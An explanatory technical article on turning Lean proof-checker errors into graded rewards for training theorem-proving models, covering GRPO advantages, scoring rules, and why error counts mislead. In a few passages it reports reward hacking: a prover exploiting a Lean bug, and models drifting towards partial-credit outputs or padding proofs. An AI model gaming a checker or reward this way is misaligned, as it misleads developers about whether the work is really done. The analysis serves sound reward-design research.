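# Checker errors and repair attempts as graded rewards for theorem provers

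## What does a proof checker report when a proof fails, and why reward it?

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write mathematical proofs in a formal language and checks every step. Lean is one of the best known, and in recent years developers have also used it to train language models. A model reads a theorem stated in Lean and writes a proof, which Lean accepts or rejects. The check needs no human, so developers can run it a very large number of times and train on the results.

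The usual training signal is a binary reward of one if Lean accepts the whole proof and zero if it does not. A proof that goes wrong only on its last line gets the same zero as one that is nonsense throughout. But Lean also prints a list of errors for a rejected proof, each with a position and some text. Researchers have proposed using this list in training, either to grade failed proofs or to reward a model for reading the errors and correcting the proof. Whether either is a good idea depends a lot on what these errors are, so it helps to start with an actual proof.

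### From text to checked proof

Here is a complete Lean proof that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold.

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces two propositions `p` and `q`, and assumes a fact `h`, that both are true. The statement to prove, `q ∧ p`, comes just before the `:=`. The word `by` is followed by tactics, which are commands that work on goals. A goal is a statement that remains to be proved, together with the facts available at that point. The proof starts with one goal, `q ∧ p`, which the tactic `constructor` splits into two, first `q` and then `p`. The line `exact h.right` proves the first by supplying the second half of `h`, and `exact h.left` proves the other by supplying the first half. The proof is then complete because no goals remain.

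Lean processes this text in several stages, described in *Elaboration and Compilation* in the official Lean Language Reference. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, and elaboration translates the tree into a much smaller core language. Tactics run during elaboration. When the elaborator reaches `by`, it executes the tactics from top to bottom, and they assemble a proof object. Finally, the kernel, a small program, checks the finished object against the rules of the logic. Lean handles one top-level command at a time, so it parses, elaborates and checks one theorem before starting the next.

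The kernel only checks what the elaborator produces, without running tactics or searching for proofs. So a bug in a tactic leads at worst to "a confusing error message, rather than an incorrect proof", according to The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*. For the same reason, most of the information a model gets about a failed proof comes from elaboration, before the kernel has anything to check.

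### Five errors and a warning

Small changes to the proof above produce each of the basic kinds of error. (The messages below are illustrations, and their wording differs a little between Lean versions.)

If the first line is missing its `:=`, the parser stops before any tactic runs and reports a parse error like `unexpected token 'by'; expected ':=', 'where' or '|'`.

If we restore the `:=` and write `exact hq` instead of `exact h.right`, the text parses, but Lean reports an unknown identifier because nothing named `hq` exists. A prover model triggers the same error when it makes up the name of a library theorem.

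If both of the last two lines are `exact h.left`, Lean reports a type mismatch because `h.left` has type `p` but the expected type is `q`. Lean represents a proposition as a type and a proof as a member of that type, so a proof of the wrong statement has the wrong type.

A tactic can also fail because it doesn't find what it searches for. The tactic `assumption` looks for an available fact identical to the goal. If it replaces `exact h.right`, it fails because `h` is the combined statement `p ∧ q`, not `q` alone. Failures of this kind in real provers often involve automation. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows one from a trigonometry problem. Three simplification tactics ran without an error, and then `nlinarith`, an automatic tactic for inequalities, stopped with "linarith failed to find a contradiction". The correct proof kept the first three tactics and differed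 only in the facts it gave to `nlinarith` as hints, two of which concerned square roots. So the failed proof was very close to a correct one, though the message did not name the missing facts.

Finally, suppose we delete the last line of the example. The remaining tactics are all correct, but the goal `p` is still open, so Lean reports `unsolved goals` and prints the goal.

A proof can also be unfinished without producing an error. The placeholder `sorry` closes any goal without proof, and people use it to outline a long argument and fill in the parts later. If `sorry` replaces `exact h.left`, Lean gives only a warning, `declaration uses 'sorry'`. Internally, Lean treats the gap as an axiom named `sorryAx`, and the command `#print axioms` shows whether a theorem depends on it. The Lean Language Reference's *Interacting with Lean* lists warnings as one of three severities, along with information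 and errors. Many warnings are harmless, but a training reward that ignored all of them would have to rule out `sorry` separately.

A training program can receive Lean's output as structured data and compute a graded reward from it. Reservoir's *A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4* documents one interface through which other programs can call Lean. The caller sends Lean text and gets back a list of messages, each with a severity, a start and end position, and the message text, plus a separate list of every `sorry` with the goal it covers.

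### How a prover learns from the verdict

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write, and reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The model samples several proofs of the same theorem, Lean checks them, and the training program makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Nobody has to supply a correct proof in advance. The 2024 paper *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* was an early example that used Lean's verdict as the reward. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method, sampling 32 proofs per theorem. They gave one reward for a fully validated proof and a lower one for any other result, including a syntax error, a type mismatch, an unsolved goal or a timeout.

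Both used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. What matters in GRPO is how an attempt did relative to the other attempts at the same theorem. If the G attempts in a group earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage means that training makes the attempt more likely, a negative one that training makes it less likely, and the size sets how hard the push is. (GRPO also limits how far a single update can move any probability.)

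If Lean accepts two of the eight proofs in a group, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted proof gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. *SPPO* (2026) derives the general form: when a share p of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1−p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1−p)). Successes therefore count for more when they are rarer. If Lean accepts only one proof of 32, that proof gets about +5.6 and each of the 31 failures only about −0.18.

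Standard GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole attempt and applies it equally to every token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote, as Kim and Yun (2026) explain in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. In the trigonometry example, the three sound opening tactics would become less likely along with the `nlinarith` call that failed.

### When every attempt fails

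If Lean rejects all eight proofs, every reward is zero and so is the mean, which makes every numerator in the formula zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but implementations guard against dividing by zero, so every attempt gets an advantage of zero. The model learns nothing from the eight proofs, despite the computation used to generate them. The same happens if all eight succeed, but that matters less because the model can already prove the theorem.

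If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1−p)^G. For a theorem that the model proves once in a hundred tries, all 32 attempts in a group fail about 72% of the time. For one it proves once in a thousand tries, the figure is about 97%. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), on training models to write code for graphics processors, works with a success rate of 6% and groups of eight, which gives about 61%.

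These figures probably understate the problem, because theorems differ in difficulty. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on grade-school word problems, not on Lean proofs. If every problem were equally hard, the average success rate of 32.5% would make 56% of groups of two all right or all wrong. The measured figure was 90%, because the model always failed on more than half of the problems and always succeeded on more than a fifth. In one training run with groups of four, every attempt failed in 54.75% of the 800 logged groups. I would not expect the exact numbers to hold for theorem proving, but the mechanism is the same, and formal theorems can be hard enough that every attempt in a group fails.

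*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two versions of GRPO across training checkpoints and finds a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. This is at best suggestive evidence that these failures affect the final model, because a weaker model will fail completely on more problems whatever the cause of its weakness.

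Developers can also avoid the problem while keeping the reward binary. Zhang and colleagues did so by training only on theorems that the model had proved between 2 and 16 times in 32 tries. But the model then never trains on theorems it cannot yet prove, which are presumably the ones its developers care about most. Larger groups also help. Nie and colleagues found that going from four attempts per group to eight raised accuracy after training from 28.4% to 81.7%. When they instead gave +1 to each correct answer and −1 to each wrong one, without comparing it with the rest of the group, accuracy reached 73.8% with groups of four and 85.8% with groups of eight.

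An all-failed group alone is therefore not a reason to grade failures, but these fixes are inadequate for the hardest theorems. A flat −1 for every failure pushes the model away from all of its attempts equally, without indicating which came closest to working. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out that when the chance of success is zero, no amount of sampling produces a signal. It proposes giving the model the start of a known solution, which requires already having one.

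### Two proposals

The first proposal is to give failed proofs different scores depending on their errors. The score might use the number of errors, their kind, or the position of the first one. Suppose four proofs all fail, with one, three, three and five errors, and each error lowers the score by the same amount. GRPO then gives them advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a group that would otherwise have produced no update now produces one. The hope is that proofs with better scores are closer to correct ones, so that the model can gradually learn to prove theorems it has never proved.

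Kim and Yun also hope to assign credit within a proof. Lean records which tactics ran without an error, so training could treat the valid opening steps of a failed proof differently from the step that broke it. They argue that this feedback is dense, because it covers every tactic, and sound, because it comes from Lean rather than from another model's guess. By "sound" they mean only that a tactic without an error is a valid step, and they say explicitly that it may contribute nothing to closing the proof.

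Because of the division by the standard deviation, partial credit in a group where every proof fails has as much effect as a real success, even if it is meant as a small bonus. Suppose four failed proofs have three, three, three and four errors. The first three each get an advantage of +0.58 and the last gets −1.73, exactly as if Lean had accepted the first three and rejected the last. Making the penalty per error a hundred times smaller doesn't change these advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. Versions of GRPO that skip the division, such as the one in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, do not have this property.

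The second proposal changes the task so that the model writes a proof, reads Lean's errors and tries again, and the reward depends on the correction. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process among proof engineers, who write partial proofs, look at the errors and revise until the proof passes, whereas public collections of proofs keep only the finished versions. A model trained on those collections has seen very little of this process.

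There is some evidence that models can learn to repair broken proofs. Wang and colleagues damaged 39,492 correct proofs in controlled ways, for example by swapping one theorem for a similar one. This produced about 260,000 broken proofs, each paired with Lean's messages and a known correction. After training on these examples, a model with 4 billion parameters repaired 27.4% of unseen broken proofs in a single try, up from 1.1%. This was supervised training, in which the model imitates given corrections, so it does not show what happens when a model is rewarded for its own corrections. Each broken proof was also made by altering a correct one, whereas a real failed attempt may not be fixable with small changes.

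A reward for correction can be binary, given only when the revised proof passes. It can also be graded, with some reward for a revision that still fails but has fewer errors than the original. Any problem with using the error list as a score also applies to the graded reward.

### What the error list was written for

Lean's check of a complete proof is sound, but its error list is meant to help people fix proofs. The worry about both proposals is that nobody designed that list to measure how far a proof is from being finished.

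The checker's verdict must be used with some care. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one someone meant. It also puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones, and recommends checking them more strictly, with a trusted copy of the theorem, a list of permitted axioms and several independent kernels. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) recounts a 2025 report that the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had exploited a bug in Lean 4.9.0. Still, everyone agrees on what a correct verdict would be, so a wrong one is a bug that somebody can fix. There is no such standard for the errors in a half-finished proof, including how many there should be.

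Lean's messages are designed for people working in an editor. In Lean's code, a message is formatted text for an editor to display, with a file name, position, severity and caption. It has no field for progress. For an unknown name, Lean suggests similar names, but The Lean Language Reference's *About: unknownIdentifier* notes that these appear only in supported editors and not in the error message, so they never reach a training program. The messages are also hard to sort by kind, because The Lean Language Reference's *Error Explanations* lists only 14 named errors and warnings, and neither a failed tactic nor `unsolved goals` is among them.

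The reported position of an error can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that after they swapped in a wrong theorem, the error could appear much later in the proof. A person can trace it back to the change, but a reward based only on the reported position will penalize the wrong step.

Lean also suppresses some errors by design. According to Lean's *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry*, when elaboration fails on one part of a proof, Lean can log an error, fill the gap with its own `sorry` and continue, and that `sorry` tends to suppress further errors. This helps people working in an editor, because the original error is more useful without the errors that follow from it. But it also means that a program's error count depends partly on how many errors Lean left out.

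## How can a list of errors be turned into a score?

GRPO requires one number for each proof, but Lean returns a list of messages. The rule for converting the list into a number matters a lot, because the same failed proof can rank first in its group under one reasonable rule and last under another.

### The main rules

Let E be the number of errors that Lean reports for a failed proof. (A proof that Lean accepts gets a separate reward, usually 1.) The simplest error-count reward is the raw count with a minus sign:

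R = −E

This has no lower limit, so a proof with 40 errors gets −40. A developer who wants to keep the reward between 0 and 1 can pick a maximum M and use

R = 1 − min(E, M) / M

With M = 10, a proof with three errors gets 0.7, and a proof with ten or more gets 0.

Long proofs have more places to go wrong, so another option is to divide by length. If L is the number of tactics in the proof, then

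R = −E / L

An error-type reward treats some errors as worse than others. The training program sorts the errors into n kinds, counts how many there are of each kind (E₁ for the first kind, and so on), and multiplies each count by a weight:

R = −(w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₙEₙ)

The raw count is the special case in which every weight is 1.

A stage reward ignores the number of errors and depends only on how far the proof got. One version has five stages:

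- Stage 0: Lean cannot parse the text.
- Stage 1: the text parses, but it contains an unknown name or a term of the wrong type.
- Stage 2: every name exists and every term has the right type, but a tactic fails.
- Stage 3: every tactic runs, and the only errors are unsolved goals.
- Stage 4: Lean accepts the proof.

The reward is R = S / 4, where S is the stage. The stages only partly follow the order in which Lean works. Parsing comes first, but unknown names, failed tactics and unsolved goals all come up during elaboration, and one proof can have all three in different places. The rule then scores the proof by its worst error.

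The remaining methods use the position of the errors. A simple one scores a proof by the share of its tactics that come before the first error, while Kim and Yun score each tactic separately.

None of these formulas handles a timeout well. If Lean runs out of time, it may have reported few errors or none, which would make −E a very good score, so the developer has to set a value for timeouts by hand. Timeouts can matter even when the reward is binary. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) compares two training runs that started from the same prover and differed in how long Lean could spend on each proof. The prover trained with a 60-second limit solved 62.4% of the 488 problems in miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, on the first try. The prover trained with a 13-second limit solved 59.8%, presumably because some slow but correct proofs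 counted as failures.

### Four failed proofs under five rules

Suppose a model makes four failed attempts to prove the same inequality, without using placeholders or tricks. Each attempt builds up to the result with `have`, a tactic that states an intermediate fact and proves it in its own block. When one block fails, Lean can usually report the error and continue to the next block, so a single proof can have several errors.

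Attempt A has 8 tactics and a missing bracket, so it doesn't parse. Attempt B has 12 tactics and cites three library theorems that don't exist. Attempt C has 10 tactics, all of which run, but three of its blocks end with a goal still open. Attempt D has 50 tactics, of which 45 run and five, all calls to `nlinarith`, fail.

The error-type reward needs weights. Here a parse error costs 4, an unknown name 2, a failed tactic 1 and an unsolved goal 0.5.

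| Rule | A: one parse error | B: three unknown names | C: three unsolved goals | D: five failed tactics | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | −1 | −3 | −3 | −5 | A, B and C tied, D |
| Count with a maximum of 10 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | A, B and C tied, D |
| Count divided by length | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.3 | −0.1 | D, A, B, C |
| Weighted by type | −4 | −6 | −1.5 | −5 | C, A, D, B |
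| Furthest stage | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | C, D, B, A |

Attempt A ranks first by raw error count and last by stage. D ranks last by raw count but first when we divide the count by length. C ranks last when we divide by length but first under both rules based on the kind of error.

The error list isn't enough to determine which ranking is right. A might be correct apart from the missing bracket, or it might contain ten more mistakes after the point where the parser stopped. The theorems that B cites might exist under slightly different names, or they might be false. C might need one more line in each block, or one of its intermediate facts might be impossible to prove.

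### What the rules leave out, and who sets the weights

The raw count uses only the number of errors, so B and C tie even though every tactic in C works. Dividing by length accounts for how much of the proof ran without an error. But D's 45 working tactics may or may not be useful, and adding ten harmless ones would improve its score from −0.1 to about −0.08.

The stage reward has the opposite problem, because it depends only on the worst kind of error. If the model fixed four of the five failures in D, the proof would still be at stage 2 and its stage reward would not change, while its raw-count reward would rise from −5 to −1. An error-type reward accounts for both the kinds and number of errors, but ignores where they are. All of these rules discard the text of the messages, including the unsolved goals that Lean prints.

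The error-type reward also depends on numbers that a developer has to make up. In the table, an unknown name carries twice the penalty of a failed tactic. One argument for this is that a model which invents theorems hasn't learned which ones are available. But the reverse weighting is just as defensible, since an invented name is sometimes very close to a real one, while a failed `nlinarith` may mean that the claimed fact is false. If we swap the two weights, B gets −3 and D gets −10, and B moves from last place to second.

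A raw count also involves a choice of weights, because it gives every error a weight of 1, and that choice is not obviously a good one. With stages, the developer has to choose their order and the gaps between them. Lean does not label most of its messages by kind, so someone has to write rules that sort them by their wording before any weights can be applied.

The right weights may also depend on the task. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, weight failures by category for program verifiers, which check code against a formal specification. Loop invariants (facts that stay true on every pass through a loop) have a weight of 0.25 when the model has to write both the code and its proof, and 1 when it is given the code and only has to write the proof. The researchers chose these weights themselves, reasoning that finding invariants is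 most of the work in the second case.

In principle, weights could come from data. Liu, Yu and He (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, had a model try to repair ten failed Lean proofs of one theorem, with five separate runs per proof and up to 32 rounds per run. Some of the proofs usually became correct within a few rounds, and others rarely did. The starting proof affected the outcome more than random variation between runs. So failed proofs differ in how fixable they are, at least for a given model, and a graded reward could measure that difference. A developer could collect many such runs and choose the weights that best predict which proofs end up correct. This would take a lot of compute, and the weights might stop working as the model improved and made different mistakes.

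### Why a small error penalty can have a large effect

Making the graded part of the reward small does not limit the damage from a bad rule when every attempt in a GRPO group fails.

Attempts A to D have the same error counts as the four failed proofs in the earlier example, so the raw count gives A an advantage of +1.41, B and C an advantage of 0, and D an advantage of −1.41. With a penalty of 0.01 per error, A is only 0.02 above the mean, but the standard deviation is also smaller, at 0.0141, so A's advantage is still +1.41.

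Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages either, because subtracting the mean removes it. So the count with a maximum of 10 gives the same advantages as the raw count, as long as no attempt has more than ten errors.

(Real implementations differ a little from this. If the guard against dividing by zero is a constant of one millionth added to the standard deviation, A's advantage with the smaller penalty changes only in the fourth decimal place. Some also divide by three instead of four when they compute the standard deviation, which gives ±1.22 instead of ±1.41, but the scaling still cancels.)

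For comparison, if Lean had accepted one of four proofs and the reward were binary, the accepted proof's advantage would have been +1.73. The raw count therefore gives A about four fifths of the advantage of an accepted proof, even though A doesn't parse. With the stage reward, A's advantage would be −1.34, so training would push the model away from A almost as hard as the raw count pushes it towards A.

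The results are very different when the group contains a success. For example, we can add a fifth attempt that Lean accepts, with a reward of 1, and compare a penalty of 0.01 per error with a penalty of 1 per error.

| Attempt | Binary reward | Penalty of 0.01 per error | Penalty of 1 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted proof | +2.00 | +2.00 | +1.57 |
| A, one error | −0.50 | −0.45 | +0.59 |
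| B and C, three errors each | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.39 |
| D, five errors | −0.50 | −0.55 | −1.37 |

With the small penalty, the advantages are nearly the same as with a binary reward. With the large penalty, A gets a positive advantage despite failing, and the accepted proof's advantage is smaller than before. So the size of the penalty matters only when the group contains a success.

On a theorem that the model almost never proves, most groups contain no success, and in those groups the error score alone determines what the model learns, even if the penalty is only 0.01. A developer could easily miss this, because the same penalty looks harmless on theorems that the model sometimes proves. A bad scoring rule would therefore do the most harm on the hardest theorems, which are also the main reason for having a graded reward.

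The same thing happens with staged rewards. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A program earned 1 if it passed verification, 0.1 if it only built, and 0 otherwise, and each group had eight programs. If one program in a group only builds and the other seven earn 0, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65. Its advantage would be the same if it had passed verification instead. In some of the outputs that the thesis examines, the model had drifted towards code that only builds. *Agnostics* (2025) reports a similar problem in ordinary code generation, where models learned to exploit a partial reward of 0.2 even though full success earned 1.

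One fix is to skip dividing by the standard deviation. With the small penalty, the accepted proof in the group of five would then have an advantage of +0.82, while A's advantage in the group with no success would be only +0.02. The graded part of the reward would have the small effect the developer intended, but it would also help less with hard theorems. Another fix is to drop every group without a success, but this removes the groups that graded rewards are meant to make useful for training.

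### What developers have used

The simplest rule is to score a proof attempt by its raw error count. No published Lean prover seems to have been trained this way, so there appear to be no published results on how well it works in Lean. Such a prover may exist, since papers don't always describe their rewards in full.

Every failure usually gets the same reward. Zhang and colleagues took this approach, so they would have given attempts A to D the same reward. They also ignored warnings as long as the proof passed. Numina's *kimina prover rl* describes a training pipeline that gives a reward of 1 when Lean verifies the proof. The pipeline also rewards correct formatting and gives the model a turn to correct its errors. The format reward is a kind of partial credit, but it depends on how the model presents its answer, not on the errors Lean reports.

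In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) graded successful proofs more finely but gave every failed proof the same fixed value. A successful proof could get extra reward for the number of tactics, for using powerful automatic tactics, or for tactics that closed a large share of the open goals. They tested each of these separately on a model that solved 63.1% of the miniF2F test problems within 32 tries. After training with the plain success-or-failure reward, it solved 68.4%. It solved 69.2% with the extra reward for the number of tactics, 68.0% with the one for automatic tactics, and 67.2% with the one for closing goals.

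The test set has 244 problems, so these differences come to between one and three problems, which could easily be noise. Ji and colleagues describe shorter proofs as better, but the formula as printed adds the number of tactics to the reward, which favours longer ones. They conclude that the simple reward is sufficient, though they still think finer ones deserve more work. We can't tell from the experiment whether grading failures would help, because no failures were graded. The training method also leaves out every group in which all attempts fail.

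*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) also grades successes, by giving more reward to correct proofs that the model was unlikely to write. The aim is to stop the model from settling on the few kinds of proof it already finds easily.

The closest thing to a graded reward for failure in Lean training scores single tactics. Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025) trained a model that writes a proof one tactic at a time, in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*. A tactic gets a negative reward if Lean rejects it and a positive reward if it applies, and a further term depends on how many goals remain. The model can therefore learn from a step without finishing the proof. Kim and Yun, who also reward individual tactics, note that only a few groups have used such detailed feedback from Lean in training.

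Graded scores are also useful in proof search, where a program has to decide which unfinished proof to work on next. *IneqAgent* (2026), a system for proving inequalities, scores candidates with hand-set weights. A candidate gains 0.35 if it compiles and 0.10 if its proof text has changed, and loses 0.20 if a Lean check times out. A change in the number of unfinished parts can move the score by up to 0.30 in either direction. A candidate with the status "failed" always gets zero, so the score distinguishes between unfinished proofs but not between failed ones.

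Liu and colleagues use a language model instead of a formula. The model sees two failed proofs with Lean's errors and picks the one that looks more likely to succeed after further repairs, considering progress, the severity of the errors and the overall strategy. This judge can use the text of the error messages, which is lost when errors are only counted. A wrong judgment during search only wastes some computation on a bad candidate, but in training it would change the prover, which could learn to write proofs that the judge overrates.

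Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek-Prover-V2 Reward Functions* documents a ready-made score that gives between 0.1 and 0.4 to a Lean proof containing `sorry`, with more for a proof that uses more tactics. There is no sign that anyone has trained a prover on it, and doing so would probably be a mistake, because a model could raise its score by adding tactics that contribute nothing.

Stage rewards are easier to find outside Lean. The Dafny thesis uses one, and *Re:Form* (2025) gives one reward for Dafny specifications that compile and another for specifications that the verifier finds consistent with the code. The thesis's checker distinguishes parse errors, compile errors, verification errors and timeouts, but its reward has only two values for programs that fail.

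The closest existing method to an error-count reward comes from programming. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) describes a reward for models that edit code in several steps. The model earns credit when an edit reduces the errors and warnings that programming tools report, in addition to the reward for finishing the task. The developer again chooses the weights. A Lean version would reward a model whenever its revised proof had fewer errors than the previous one, which makes sense only if the error count tends to fall as a proof nears completion.

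## Why can the error count rise as a proof gets better?

In Lean, the error count can rise as a proof improves, even without reward hacking. One cause is masking, where an error stops Lean from reaching later parts of the proof, so fixing it reveals any mistakes there. Another is a cascade, where a single mistake produces several errors.

### What Lean checks after an error

Lean's behaviour after an error has changed over time. The description here follows the manual for Lean 4.28.0, except where it names another version.

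Parse errors hide the most mistakes. After one, the parser skips the rest of the theorem and resumes at the next top-level command, so Lean reports none of the mistakes in between. Lean's *Releases* mentions a tool that lets a parser recover from errors, but it is mainly for small languages embedded in Lean.

A failed tactic ends the block it is in, because each tactic works on the goals the previous one left, and a failure leaves no reliable goals. The Lean Language Reference's *The Tactic Language* compares a failure to a programming exception, which will "bubble up" until something surrounding it handles it. If nothing handles the failure, Lean logs one error and abandons the rest of the proof.

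Some constructs do allow error recovery, in which Lean itself fills the failed goal with `sorry` and continues checking. Bullets, written `·`, work this way. Each bullet contains the proof of one goal, so Lean can report a failure in one bullet and still check the next. Lean can also recover from failures inside `case`, which selects a goal by name, and inside a `have` step whose proof has its own `by` block.

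Some tactics need error recovery switched off. The documentation for Lean's tactic framework gives `first` as an example, which tries several alternatives until one succeeds. If Lean filled failed goals with `sorry` inside `first`, a failed alternative could look like a success and the later ones would never run.

The `sorry` that Lean inserts also suppresses some later messages, including the usual warning about `sorry`. Lean does not report certain internal exceptions, which is why it accepted without an error a proof posted by Prinz (2026) that contains `fail`, a tactic that always fails. According to an issue on Lean's GitHub, `apply` and `exact` also hide errors if a library defines a second tactic with the same syntax. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, does this for `apply`. So the error list can depend on which libraries a file imports.

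### A correction that exposes three errors

The following example is constructed. The theorem says that if p, q and r all hold, then q, r and p all hold.

```
theorem rotate (p q r : Prop) (h : p ∧ q ∧ r) : q ∧ r ∧ p := by
  left
  · assumption
  · assumption
  · assumption
```

The tactic `left` reduces a goal of the form "a or b" to proving a. This goal is an "and", so `left` fails. Nothing around it handles the failure, so Lean reports one error and never reaches the bullets.

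Suppose the model replaces `left` with `refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩`, which correctly splits the goal into q, r and p. Lean now reaches the three bullets, which all fail because `h` is still the combined statement and matches none of the goals. Lean continues after a failed bullet, so it reports three errors. To finish the proof, the model must replace the `assumption` lines with `exact h.2.1`, `exact h.2.2` and `exact h.1`, which pick out the right parts of `h`.

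| State of the proof | Errors reported | Lines still to change |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with `left` | 1 | 4 |
| Starts with `refine`, no bullets fixed | 3 | 3 |
| One bullet fixed | 2 | 2 |
| Two bullets fixed | 1 | 1 |
| All bullets fixed | 0 | 0 |

Every edit in this sequence is an improvement, but the first one triples the error count. If a GRPO group contained only the first two versions and the reward were the raw count, the `left` version would get an advantage of +1 and the `refine` version −1. The `left` version also ties with a proof that is one line from completion. (Scoring by the share of tactics before the first error would rank the first two versions correctly.)

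### A typo that produces three errors

This example is also constructed. The theorem is the same, except that the assumption is now part of the statement and the tactic `intro` names it.

```
theorem rotate' (p q r : Prop) : p ∧ q ∧ r → q ∧ r ∧ p := by
  intro hpr
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  · exact hpqr.2.1
  · exact hpqr.2.2
  · exact hpqr.1
```

The model left a letter out of `intro hpqr`. Each bullet then refers to a name that doesn't exist, so Lean reports three unknown identifiers. Adding the letter completes the proof. Ranked by raw error count, this proof still falls below the `left` version, which has four wrong lines.

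Lean's error recovery can also cause a cascade. van Doorn (2024), in *have tactic error recovery*, gave an example with a wrong `have` step followed by a correct last line. Lean reported an error at the wrong step and another saying that the last line had no goals to prove. When the same wrong expression was inside its own `by` block, the second error disappeared. Another Lean user proposed a fix in the same discussion, and Lean's release notes list the change as an improvement to `have`'s error recovery. So the number of errors for a proof like this depends on the version of Lean.

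### Same mistakes, different counts

How a model divides its proof into blocks also affects the count. If we remove the three bullet marks from the `refine` version above but keep the `assumption` lines, the checker stops at the first failure in the proof. The count drops from three to one, even though the mistakes are the same.

As a simplified example, suppose a proof has ten steps and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. If every step has its own block, Lean reports 10e errors on average. If all ten steps are in one block, Lean stops at the first failure, so it reports 1 − (1 − e)¹⁰ errors on average.

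| Chance that a step is wrong | Average errors, ten separate blocks | Average errors, one block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.97 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.80 |

Suppose a model starts with single-block proofs and an error rate of 0.30. If it halves its error rate and also learns to divide its proofs into separate blocks, its average error count rises from 0.97 to 1.5. If it halves its error rate but keeps writing single-block proofs, the count falls only to 0.80. For a proof in one block, the error count is therefore not much more informative than a binary reward.

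Limits on computation also change the error count. Lean measures its work on a theorem in heartbeats, which are based on memory allocation instead of clock time. A tactic that pushes the theorem's total over the limit fails with an error, so a slow early step can make a correct later one fail. Raising the limit can then remove the error without changing the proof.

The training program's own time limit can also lower a correct proof's score. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, from the Swiss university EPFL, reports rechecking 870 proofs that had timed out at 60 seconds. With ten minutes per proof, Lean finished checking 797 and accepted 463 of those (58.1%). A score that treats a timeout as a severe error would have penalized all 463 correct proofs.

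Developers may also keep only the first few messages, which in effect caps the count. The EPFL researchers group messages by line, so a count based on their grouping would depend on where the model puts its line breaks.

Updating Lean can change the error count for the same text. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.14.0* (2024), `apply` and `simp` stopped disabling error recovery in that release. An error in the expression given to one of these tactics may no longer stop it, so Lean may report later errors that it used to miss. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes a kernel error, `deep recursion detected`, that used to depend on the computer and the Lean build but now depends on a fixed setting.

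The verdict is much more stable than the error count. The EPFL researchers checked 23,092 proofs with both Lean 4.9.0-rc1 and Lean 4.15.0, and the two versions gave the same verdict on 98.9% of them. They did not compare error counts, which can change even when both versions reject the proof.

### What collections of failed proofs show

Two large public datasets come close to showing how often real failed proofs contain masked errors and cascades, and which messages are most common, but neither dataset's paper gives a breakdown by message type.

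Wang and colleagues built APRIL, a collection of deliberately damaged proofs, for their repair experiment. They took 56,090 proofs from public sources, kept those that Lean 4.22.0-rc4 accepted, and damaged them in four ways. For each broken proof, they also recorded the line where the error appeared and the goal at that point.

| How they damaged the proof | Broken proofs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped one theorem for a similar one | 154,870 | 59.5% |
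| Swapped one to three tactics for similar ones | 62,150 | 23.9% |
| Had a language model rewrite the end of the proof | 24,786 | 9.5% |
| Had a language model fill in one hidden line | 18,319 | 7.0% |

These are frequencies of planted mistakes, not of Lean's messages. Wang and colleagues' procedure treated every theorem used in a proof as a separate candidate for swapping, which by itself would produce a large share of theorem swaps. They argue instead that the share reflects how common mismatches are in real proof work. I wouldn't use these numbers to set the weights in an error-type reward.

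APRIL contains evidence of masking. A proof in the tactic group can have up to three planted mistakes, and the researchers warn in their prompt for generating explanations that the error "may only reflect the first encountered failure". In a method they abandoned, they asked a language model to plant a single common mistake, and it sometimes produced several cascading errors instead.

In another abandoned method, a model filled a gap in the middle of a proof without accounting for the lines after it. This led to errors saying that no goals were left to solve. Such an error can appear when the new text has already proved the goal, leaving nothing for the later lines to prove. The proof might then need only a few lines deleted.

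An error can appear far from its cause. If a model writes `have h := some_theorem x` and picks the wrong theorem, Lean can accept the line and give `h` the wrong statement. The error then appears only when a later step uses `h`. Wang and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

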